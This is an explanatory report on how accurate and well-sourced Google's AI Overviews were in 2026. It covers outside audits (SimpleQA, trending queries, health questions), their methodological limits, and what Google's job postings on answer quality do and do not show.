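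Google replied that the workers were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. It said it chooses suppliers carefully, expects them to treat workers fairly and audits them against its code of conduct. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment. In earlier cases involving other contract staff, the US labour board had ruled that Alphabet controlled them enough to count as their employer. Alphabet was contesting those rulings in court.

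The Communications Workers of America, the Alphabet union's parent organisation, has published similar complaints, including one from an anonymous writing evaluator at GlobalLogic who felt "treated like a robot". None of this shows that the raters' labels were worse as a result. But if managers do delete posts about working conditions, raters have one less way to warn that they don't have enough time to check answers properly.

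## How accurate were AI Overviews in 2026?

In the best-known outside test of 2026, AI Overviews correctly answered 91% of a set of hard factual questions. For more than half of those correct answers, the linked pages did not fully support the text.

### True answers and supported answers

An overview that put Tarnbrook's value at $40 million and linked only to the press release would be right, but the reader couldn't confirm the figure.

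An overview can also accurately repeat a page that is wrong, like the one about eating rocks. The New York Times gave another example in an April article, which The Star in Malaysia also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast co-host, published a blog post naming himself the winner of a hot-dog-eating championship he had made up. A day later, he asked Google for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and it listed him first and cited his victory. Google told the Times that most such examples come from searches people wouldn't really do. That is a fair response to the hot-dog example, but less so to the alleged football-player fraud.

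Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three linked pages, one had no opening date, another was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave 1986 in one sentence and 1987 in another, so it both contradicted and supported the answer. Asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google said there was no record of it, even though the overview linked to the right page, which lists Ma.

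### The test for the New York Times

The AI startup Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, ran the test at the newspaper's request. It used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 hard factual questions with known answers. Oumi's software entered each question into Google and saved the overview and the passages it linked to. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the passages supported each claim.

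| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini generation | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers without full support | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported | about 54% | about 40% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it, and Oumi gives 39% for February. With this many questions, the six-point rise in accuracy is far too large to be chance. But readers were less likely in February than in October to get an answer that was both right and fully checkable. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked the Times: "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

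The 56% is easy to misread because the judgements of correctness and support cover different amounts of text. An overview counted as correct if it got the question right, regardless of what else it said, but as fully supported only if every claim in it was supported, including incidental ones.

This makes the measure sensitive to an overview's length. If each claim had an independent 90% chance of being supported, an overview with five claims would be fully supported 59% of the time, and one with eight claims only 43%. Some of the rise from 37% to 56% could therefore have come from longer overviews, even if individual claims were no less reliable.

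Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, along with page titles and addresses. A claim failed if its support appeared only elsewhere on the page. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may have used text outside those passages, or pages that Google did not link. It found support for 67% of individual claims, which probably underestimates the share a reader could confirm by reading the linked pages in full.

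The most widely repeated figure was the newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate assumes every search produces an overview. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would give 51 million wrong answers. If overviews appeared at the 13.7% rate that Xu and colleagues found for trending queries, the total would be about 7 million an hour. Both figures also assume that people's ordinary questions are as hard as SimpleQA's.

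### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Google complained that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. Readers objected that one AI system was marking another, a point the Times also raised.

Errors in the answer key are a real but probably limited problem. Google has its own fact-checked version of the benchmark, with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. With reported accuracy at 91%, three points is a third of the 9% error rate, so the true error rate on these questions could be noticeably lower than reported. But a faulty key can't easily explain the rise in accuracy from October to February, since both rounds used the same questions.

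Google is right that the questions are unrepresentative. Few people search for facts like the year of Yo-Yo Ma's induction, so the 9% shouldn't be taken as the error rate of Google Search. It isn't clear whether that figure is too high or too low. Many everyday questions are easier than SimpleQA's, but a question about liver tests has no single short answer, and a benchmark of dates and names doesn't test whether answers leave out needed context.

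Google also publishes factual tests of its own models. In one, Gemini 3 got 28% of the questions wrong without Search. If the questions were similar in difficulty, searching first removed about two-thirds of the errors, which is good evidence for Google's basic design.

The use of AI judges matters more for the support figure than for the accuracy figure. Checking an overview against a known date is simple, but models and people often disagree about whether a passage supports a sentence. Oumi checked HallOumi's judgments by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found almost no mistakes, but 25 is a small sample for validating a headline figure.

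Some outside evidence suggests that the judge was too strict. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) compared an earlier, public version of HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements from health overviews. The coders found support for 67% of the statements and the model for 54%. The newer version may not have this problem. If it does, the Times reported too many answers as lacking support.

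### Eleven per cent of claims

In a paper for the Internet Measurement Conference in October 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery avoided artificial questions by using searches that were trending on Google. Every day for 40 days from 13 March, their software collected trending American queries in 19 categories and ran each one in a fresh browser with no search history. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews.

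Xu and colleagues checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews, not whether the overviews were true. Their software opened each overview in full and downloaded the linked pages. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast model split each overview into single factual claims, about 13 on average. It then compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | Example |
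|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (the sources had only the previous year's time and a typical length) |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one source had 2023) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source described a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
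| Not found | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS (no source mentioned AXS) |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims without proper support. The 2.7% is the most worrying part, because the page Google cites to support the claim contains evidence against it.

Two people checked each stage of the work. In 100 overviews, they found that Grok had extracted 1,379 claims, 24 of them faulty, and missed 273 facts. They then relabelled 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label. After they settled their disagreements, their labels matched Grok's on 98. Both errors overstated Google's accuracy. Twenty verdicts per label is a small sample, but this check is stronger than the one behind the newspaper's figures.

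Sports made up 51% of the sampled queries because sports trend heavily. Health made up 0.5%, with 74 overviews in total. The study is therefore a good guide to how Google handles current news and sports fixtures, but a poor one for health questions.

The researchers also could not download pages from social media and video sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which supplied 14.2% of the links. A claim that came from a YouTube video would therefore count as "not found". Xu and colleagues calculated that if those pages supported every contradicted or "not found" claim in the overviews that linked to them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

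Constantly changing pages also distorted the results. Only 48% of claims about climate, a category full of weather forecasts, had support, because the temperatures on the linked pages had changed by the time the software read them. The true share of unsupported claims is probably between 5% and 11%.

That is much better than the one-third of claims that failed in Oumi's test. The difference shrinks if you count whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, close to the 44% of correct answers in the February test. A typical overview has 13 claims, so even a low failure rate per claim leaves most overviews with at least one unsupported claim.

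The unsupported claims were also concentrated in certain overviews. If they had been scattered at random, only about 22% of overviews would have had none. 205 overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims, and 64 of those had support for none. Engineers should find it easier to detect and withhold a small number of very bad overviews than to catch the same errors spread evenly.

An engineer who reruns a query that gave a bad answer and gets a good one can't be sure the fault is fixed, because the overview may have changed anyway. When the same query produced overviews on different days, the wording was identical in 0.06% of comparisons and the set of links in 0.24%.

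### Better sources would not be enough

On average, 29.8% of the domains that an overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for overviews by different criteria than it uses to rank pages. Query fan-out could also explain much of this, since a page might rank highly for a related search but not for the words the user typed.

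Improving the first page of results doesn't necessarily improve the overview above it, so the engineers need to record which pages the overview used and test those separately.

Sources that AI Overviews cited from outside the first page of search results averaged 0.758 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on ratings of news sites by experts and the public. Cited sources that were also on the first page averaged 0.724. Overall, the sites cited in Overviews scored higher than those on the first page (0.732 against 0.645). This advantage partly depends on the scale, and it disappeared when the researchers used a measure based on how news sites link to each other.

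The credibility of the sources and support for the claims were barely correlated (about 0.045, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Using more credible sites would therefore probably not reduce unsupported claims by much, though it would mean fewer answers like the one about hot dogs.

The correlation doesn't test whether the page Google fetched contained the answer, and even a credible site's page may not. Some of the claims labelled "not found" may have arisen because the model had to fill that gap, and fetching a page with the answer might prevent them. It wouldn't have helped with Yo-Yo Ma, where Google had the right page and the model got it wrong. Fixing both kinds of error takes work on how answers are written and checked, as well as on search.

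### Health questions

The largest health audit of the year found much weaker support. On 16–18 September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each question. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

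Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria, and the public version of HallOumi compared the overviews' statements with the cited pages.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Points earned for accuracy | 54.2% |
| Points earned for completeness | 21.6% |
| Overviews with a false or harmful claim that physicians had specifically warned against | 22.2% of 2,065 |
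| Emergencies referred with appropriate urgency | 94.9% of 413 |
| Cited statements that a cited page supported | 56.7% |
| Factual statements with no citation, as a share of all statements | 20.8% |

Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for leaving something out and 11% for stating something wrong, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half of the advice was false. The British Liver Trust complained about such omissions in January, and a benchmark of dates and names would never detect them.

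The 22.2% covers only questions where physicians had named a particular mistake to avoid, such as recommending blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. It is not an error rate for all health questions, but even if none of the other overviews contained anything harmful, the rate for the whole sample would be about 13%.

The 56.7% figure already includes a correction for HallOumi's strictness. The correction is based on only 100 hand-coded statements, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was on none of the cited pages.

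HealthBench puts AI Overviews at a disadvantage in some ways. Its questions are much longer than normal searches, with a median of 31 words, and some are several turns of a conversation pasted together. Its marking schemes suit chatbot answers, which are usually longer than overviews and so can cover more of the points being marked. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis on single questions of up to 44 words and reached the same main conclusions. The marker, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other.

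These results look very different from those in Xu and colleagues' study of 74 health overviews, where 94.8% of claims had support. Short trending queries are easier than complicated medical histories, and the two teams used different judges. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, while the Northwestern team checked the pages attached to each statement. Averaging the two figures would be a mistake, but the September study is closer to what a patient with a complicated problem would see.

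Most surprisingly, Overviews with citations scored no better than those without. They scored 39.2% on accuracy and completeness combined, compared with 40.4% for Overviews without any citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training, that the cited pages may be out of date, or that Google may write the answer first and look for links afterwards. In its November document, Google describes adding links after writing the answer, which fits the last explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

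If that's right, readers can tell little about the quality of a health answer from whether it has a link. Overviews also cited nothing for 17.6% of the high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones, although this gap was smaller for short questions.

An earlier audit used AI judges only to sort the sources into categories. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, had people assess the results of 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. Overviews appeared for 84% of the queries and were nearly always relevant. But when an overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. The comparison doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

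Hu and colleagues found medical safeguards in only 11% of the overviews. Google had written in 2025 that overviews on many health queries advise people to consult an expert or verify what they read, but such advice seems to have been rare, at least on these topics.

### Why the new engineers can't take the credit

Google advertised the two Cambridge jobs around 11 December 2025. Anyone hired would have been at the company for at most two months before the February round of the SimpleQA test, and quite possibly hadn't started by then. The new hires almost certainly did not contribute to the rise from 85% to 91%.

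The change of model is the most obvious explanation for the improvement between October and February, but this is uncertain because Google adjusts its ranking and display rules all the time, and the web also changed during that period. In November 2025 Google began sending only the most difficult overview questions to Gemini 3, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. In late January 2026 it made Gemini 3 the default for overviews worldwide, according to Google's *Just ask anything*.

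Later measurements can't be lined up with the earlier ones to show a trend.

| Searches made | Questions | Support judged against | Claims or statements with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Hard facts from SimpleQA | Linked passages | 67% |
| March–April 2026 | Trending searches | Full text of all cited pages | 89% |
| September 2026 | Health conversations | Pages cited for the statement | 57% |

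The sharp rise in the spring and fall by the autumn in the last column may not reflect changes in the quality of overviews, because the questions, the judges and the definition of support all changed between the rows. Any of these changes could move the figure by more than a good team of engineers could in a year.

Google changed the model again on 12 November 2026, making Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode and starting to use it for the hardest overview questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). In *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Stein (2026) promised "more helpful, visual, and intuitive responses". The November ranking update was also under way, so a better test result in December could be due to the model, the ranking or the engineers.

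Repeating the SimpleQA test with the same judges would show whether overviews had improved since February. To find out why, Google would have to compare versions of its system that differ only in the engineers' changes, with the same model writing both sets of answers. It can do this internally but has not published any such comparison.

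## How did the jobs Google advertised change later in 2026?

The two December jobs covered AI answers to almost any question. From April 2026, Google also advertised jobs on answers about particular subjects, and more jobs on how it measures quality. On 3 April, it was looking for a manager for its Search Intelligence Trust team. Five days later, Google's *Senior Software Engineer, Generative AI, Search Health* (2026) advertised work on AI Mode responses. In August, Google's *Senior Software Engineer, Search AI Quality* (2026) covered answers about live events, and Google's *Staff Software Engineer, Search Evaluation and Quality Team* (2026) covered deciding how to measure a feature before anyone builds it.

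The best-paid job was *Principal Engineer, Health (Search Vertical)*. The posting is undated, but the job site Mediabistro had a copy by 30 April. Two junior jobs, *Software Engineer III, AI/ML, Search News Intelligence* (2026) and *Software Engineer III, AI/ML, Search Intelligence Freshness*, involved supplying AI answers with current news.

| Date | Team | Main duties | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
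| 11 Dec 2025 | AI Answers Quality (senior) | Train models, build autoraters, investigate bad responses, decide when to show a summary | $166,000–$244,000 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | AI Answers Quality (junior) | Train models, run live experiments, decide when to show a summary | $141,000–$202,000 |
| 3 Apr 2026 | Search Intelligence Trust | Manage over 20 engineers on a team that develops safeguards for health, civics and finance | $262,000–$365,000 |
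| 8 Apr 2026 | Search Health | Improve the accuracy, tone and style of AI Mode responses | $174,000–$252,000 |
| By 30 Apr 2026 | Health, in Search | Lead the work on health answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode | $307,000–$427,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Search News Intelligence | Find and rank fresh web and social content | $147,000–$211,000 |
| By early June 2026 | Search Intelligence Freshness | Give the models current news | $147,000–$211,000 |
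| 5 June 2026 | AI Answers Quality | Improve measurements, run live experiments, guard against regressions | $147,000–$211,000 |
| 14 Aug 2026 | Search Verticals | Keep answers on sports, stock quotes, weather and travel correct and current | $174,000–$252,000 |
| 17 Aug 2026 | Search Evaluation Infrastructure | Set quality measures early and improve autoraters | $207,000–$300,000 |

Some similar-sounding jobs don't belong in the comparison. Google's *Staff ML Engineer, Search AI Generated Content Quality* (2026) mentions factuality and freshness, but the job concerns AI-written stories that Google recommends in its Discover feed and in notifications, to people who haven't searched for anything. Google's *Staff Engineer, AIO and AIM, Search Intelligence* (2026) covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the engineer would design the systems behind them, with the growth of Search in India as a main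 goal. The posting gives no salary.

### Safeguards for health, civics and finance

The Search Intelligence Trust team develops "safeguards, model improvements, and ranking refinements" for questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm. Google gives no examples, but for a question about a voter registration deadline, a ranking refinement could put the election office's page above a news article from the previous election. A model improvement could train Gemini to keep the year and state with the date. A safeguard could withhold the overview unless the deadline appears on an official page.

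The manager would decide which of these to do first and coach the engineers who build them. The manager would also help Search launch new features, including more personalised ones, and solve the safety problems they bring. Google preferred candidates with experience in content safety, digital well-being or trust and safety, which neither December posting mentions.

### Health answers in AI Mode

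The Search Health engineer would build datasets and autoraters, work out why responses go wrong, and test changes on real users. Suppose many people ask AI Mode about a mole that has changed shape, and the responses put the advice to see a doctor below five paragraphs on skin types. The engineer could collect such questions, write down what a good response contains, and have an autorater score the current responses. The engineer might then rewrite the model's instructions and compare the old and new versions in a live experiment. If new instructions weren't enough, the engineer would work with the Gemini team on the model itself.

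The tone of a health answer can affect what people do. A response that begins "most changes like this are harmless" may be accurate and still persuade someone to wait.

Google also lists personalisation and the use of its own and other companies' data in AI Mode. This could help with the problem in the liver-test overviews, because a system that knew the patient's age and sex could give a more suitable range. It could also make mistakes harder to spot, because a false answer based on outdated stored information would look as if it had been written for that patient.

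The engineer needs three years' experience with machine-learning infrastructure, whereas the December jobs required none. Neither the Search Health job nor the principal engineer job requires medical training, so people with clinical knowledge would presumably have to come from elsewhere in the company.

The principal engineer needed 15 years of software development experience and would be responsible for the factuality, helpfulness and structure of health answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google expected this person to "build a core Health team within Search" and to connect Search with Google Health and other apps.

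### A shorter advert for the same team

The June vacancy on the AI Answers Quality team was open to applicants in Mountain View as well as Cambridge. Google preferred people with experience in information retrieval, search quality, ranking and machine learning. For the junior December job, it had preferred experience with the programming languages Kotlin or C++ and with accessible technologies.

Experience in retrieval and ranking would help an engineer find out whether the right page reached the model. If an overview gave Tarnbrook's old valuation, for example, the engineer could check whether the trade magazine's article had ranked too low or the system had fetched it but picked a passage without the new figure, since each problem would need a different fix.

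The June posting also omits the word "factual" and the duties to train language models and decide whether a summary should appear, all of which were in the December posting. Someone most likely shortened the text, though a reader who examined it as closely as the press examined job adverts in January could conclude that Google had stopped caring whether its answers were true.

### Answers that go out of date

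Live events are hard for a system that writes from web pages. An article published at half-time may give the score as 1–1, and an overview that repeats it at full time will be wrong if the score has changed, even though it matches its source. Share prices and flight times go out of date in the same way. The engineer in the August job might make the system take such figures from a live data feed, show when they were last updated, or leave them out when the feed is down.

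These answers are easier to check automatically than health advice, because the correct score soon becomes available. Google wanted automated tests that detect errors faster and "establish self-improvement loops", but didn't explain how these loops would work. The system might compare its answers with the final scores and turn each mistake into a new test or training example. This would require reliable data, since a delayed feed would cause correct answers to be marked as wrong.

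The Freshness job deals with a related problem. A language model's "parametric knowledge", which is what it learned in training, goes out of date. For example, it won't include the news that a football club dismissed its coach this morning. Google wanted the engineer to supply the models with current news so that they would rely less on parametric knowledge.

Google had worked on freshness before 2026. Its job ad *Staff Software Engineer, Search Verticals*, online by January 2025, called for "quality, freshness, and diversity of content".

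### Evaluation-driven development

Evaluation-Driven Development (EDD) means deciding how to measure a feature before building it. Suppose a team wants AI Mode to answer questions about whether a particular ferry is running today. Under EDD, the team would first collect perhaps 500 questions, agree that a good answer gives today's status and the time of the last update, and set a pass mark. This would make it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results than if the team built a version, tried a few dozen questions and discussed whether the answers looked good.

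Google wanted the engineer to introduce EDD for generative AI features in one part of Search and replace "subjective quality assessments" with objective measures. Somebody still has to judge what counts as helpful, but a written standard lets other people see that decision and argue with it.

The engineer would also lead an autorater "hillclimb", in which engineers try many small changes and keep the ones that raise a score. Some scores rise by luck. If 20 versions of an autorater all agreed with human raters 90% of the time, and engineers tested each on a different random set of 500 answers, the best would score about 92.5% on average. The team would seem to have gained 2.5 points from changes that did nothing. Testing the best version on new answers would show that the gain wasn't real.

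Two details in the posting are a little worrying for accuracy. Google named "helpfulness" as an early dimension to measure but didn't mention factuality. It also wanted quality measures to align with "long-term user growth metrics", which, like clicks, can fail to detect false answers that people believe.

EDD also depends on repeatable tests, which are difficult to run on AI Overviews because the overviews' wording changes so often. In March, Google advertised a job in Bengaluru to address this problem, *Senior Software Engineer, SSI Eval Reliability, Search Platforms* (2026). Google wanted "stable, noise-free environments" for large tests of AI Overviews and AI Mode, so that engineers could tell the effect of their own change from random variation. It advertised two more measurement jobs that year, *Software Engineer, Search Evaluation Platforms* (2026) in April and *Senior Software Engineer,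 Search AI Rater Quality* in August.

### What a posting can prove

In January, Tech Newsday had to infer that Google recognised "quality gaps" in its answers. In August, Google itself wrote of "critical quality gaps on high-visibility queries in Search and AI Mode", a clearer admission than anything in the December postings. Job postings are fairly good evidence of the problems a team knows about, but Google's wording doesn't show how often the answers were wrong or whether they were getting worse.

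Postings don't show how many people a team has, whether Google hired anyone, how much it spent or whether the work succeeded. The page for the principal engineer's job now says applications have closed. Google may have filled the job or cancelled it.

Counting postings is also unreliable, because a count by date could include the same vacancy twice. Another job board, BYP Network, dates the principal engineer's job to 9 June and lists a top salary $1,000 higher. Google had also posted a job with the same title as the EDD job by 12 July, under a different job number, so the August posting is probably a repeat.

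Small differences in wording between postings may mean nothing. For example, Google posted two jobs three days apart in August that mention SVI, a part of Search. One posting spells out the abbreviation as "Search Verticals and Infrastructure" and the other as "Search Verticals and International".

The advertised salary range for junior engineers rose from $141,000–$202,000 in December to $147,000–$211,000 by late April, and the senior range rose by a similar proportion. But Google was already offering the new senior range on 13 March for a job detecting spam. Jobs outside Search seem to share these ranges, since Google's *Research Engineer, Health and Home Intelligence* (2025) had the same pay in December as the junior AI Answers job. So Google probably raised its standard salary ranges by about 3% to 5% early in 2026, rather than offering extra money for work on accuracy.

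The sample is the hardest problem, because job boards copy only some of Google's vacancies and delete many old ones, which makes recent hiring look busier. Suppose 5% of Search vacancies concern health, both before and after January, and the boards preserve 20 vacancies from each period. The chance of finding no health jobs in the earlier group and at least two in the later one is about 9%, even though nothing changed. Across ten unrelated subjects with the same 5% share, the chance of seeing this false trend at least once is about 63%. Searching for jobs about accuracy makes the problem worse, because it turns up the postings that fit the suspected trend.

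### Did Google move towards high-stakes topics?

The Guardian published its health investigation in January, and by the end of April Google had advertised the trust manager's job and two jobs on health answers. One version of the principal engineer's posting, Google's *Principal Engineer, Health* on the job site Mimi, is weak evidence of a connection. It includes the sentence "Health is now a Google-level OKR". OKR stands for "objectives and key results", a system for setting company goals, and "now" suggests a recent change. But the sentence isn't in the copies on other job boards, and it doesn't mention the Guardian or errors.

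Google was concerned about AI health information well before 2026. By October 2024, it had posted a job called *Generative AI Health Information Quality Clinical Specialist, Health*, for clinicians to evaluate AI output for safety and other problems. In November 2024, Google was offering $123,000 to $180,000 for the role and required a clinical degree and at least three years of clinical experience. By March 2025, Google had also set its "even higher bar" for sources on health and money. The clinicians' job was in Google Health, a company-wide effort, and the posting doesn't mention Search, so Search may still have first set up its own health engineering team in 2026.

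Google's earlier trust and safety postings are less relevant than their titles suggest. *Manager, Trust and Safety, Generative AI Safety Search*, online by December 2024, was for someone to reduce violations of Google's content policies. The title of *Engineering Analyst Manager, Trust and Safety, Search Intelligence* (2025) resembles the name of the April 2026 team, but another Google posting with the same title describes work on web spam, privacy and search removals. *Senior Engineering Analyst, Trust and Safety Search*, from August 2025, also focused on spam and harmful content.

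The closest match is Google's ad for a *Senior Engineering Analyst, AI Overviews, Search*, who would help establish measures of "Generative-AI issues" and run evaluations. Google had published the ad by June 2025. It shows that trust staff were already measuring problems in AI answers, though it doesn't single out health, civics or finance.

No earlier posting under the name Search Intelligence Trust has turned up. But the manager Google advertised for in April was to lead more than 20 engineers, and Google described the team's specialism in the present tense. Google could hardly have hired that many new engineers in the three months after the Guardian's article, so the team either existed before January or drew on engineers who already worked at Google.

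Google's plans for health products could also explain the health jobs, because if Google encourages people to ask more health questions, it needs more engineers to work on the answers, with or without bad publicity. At an event on 17 March, Google promoted AI Mode as a way to ask longer, more nuanced health questions. In April, its devices division advertised Google's *Health in Gemini and Search Lead, Technical Program Management* (2026), a job bringing health features to several Google products.

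The August job on live events doesn't fit a general move towards high-stakes topics either, because a wrong football score rarely harms anyone. The postings support only the narrower conclusion that Search was building a dedicated health engineering team by the spring of 2026. That conclusion would need revising if a Search Health posting from 2025 were found.
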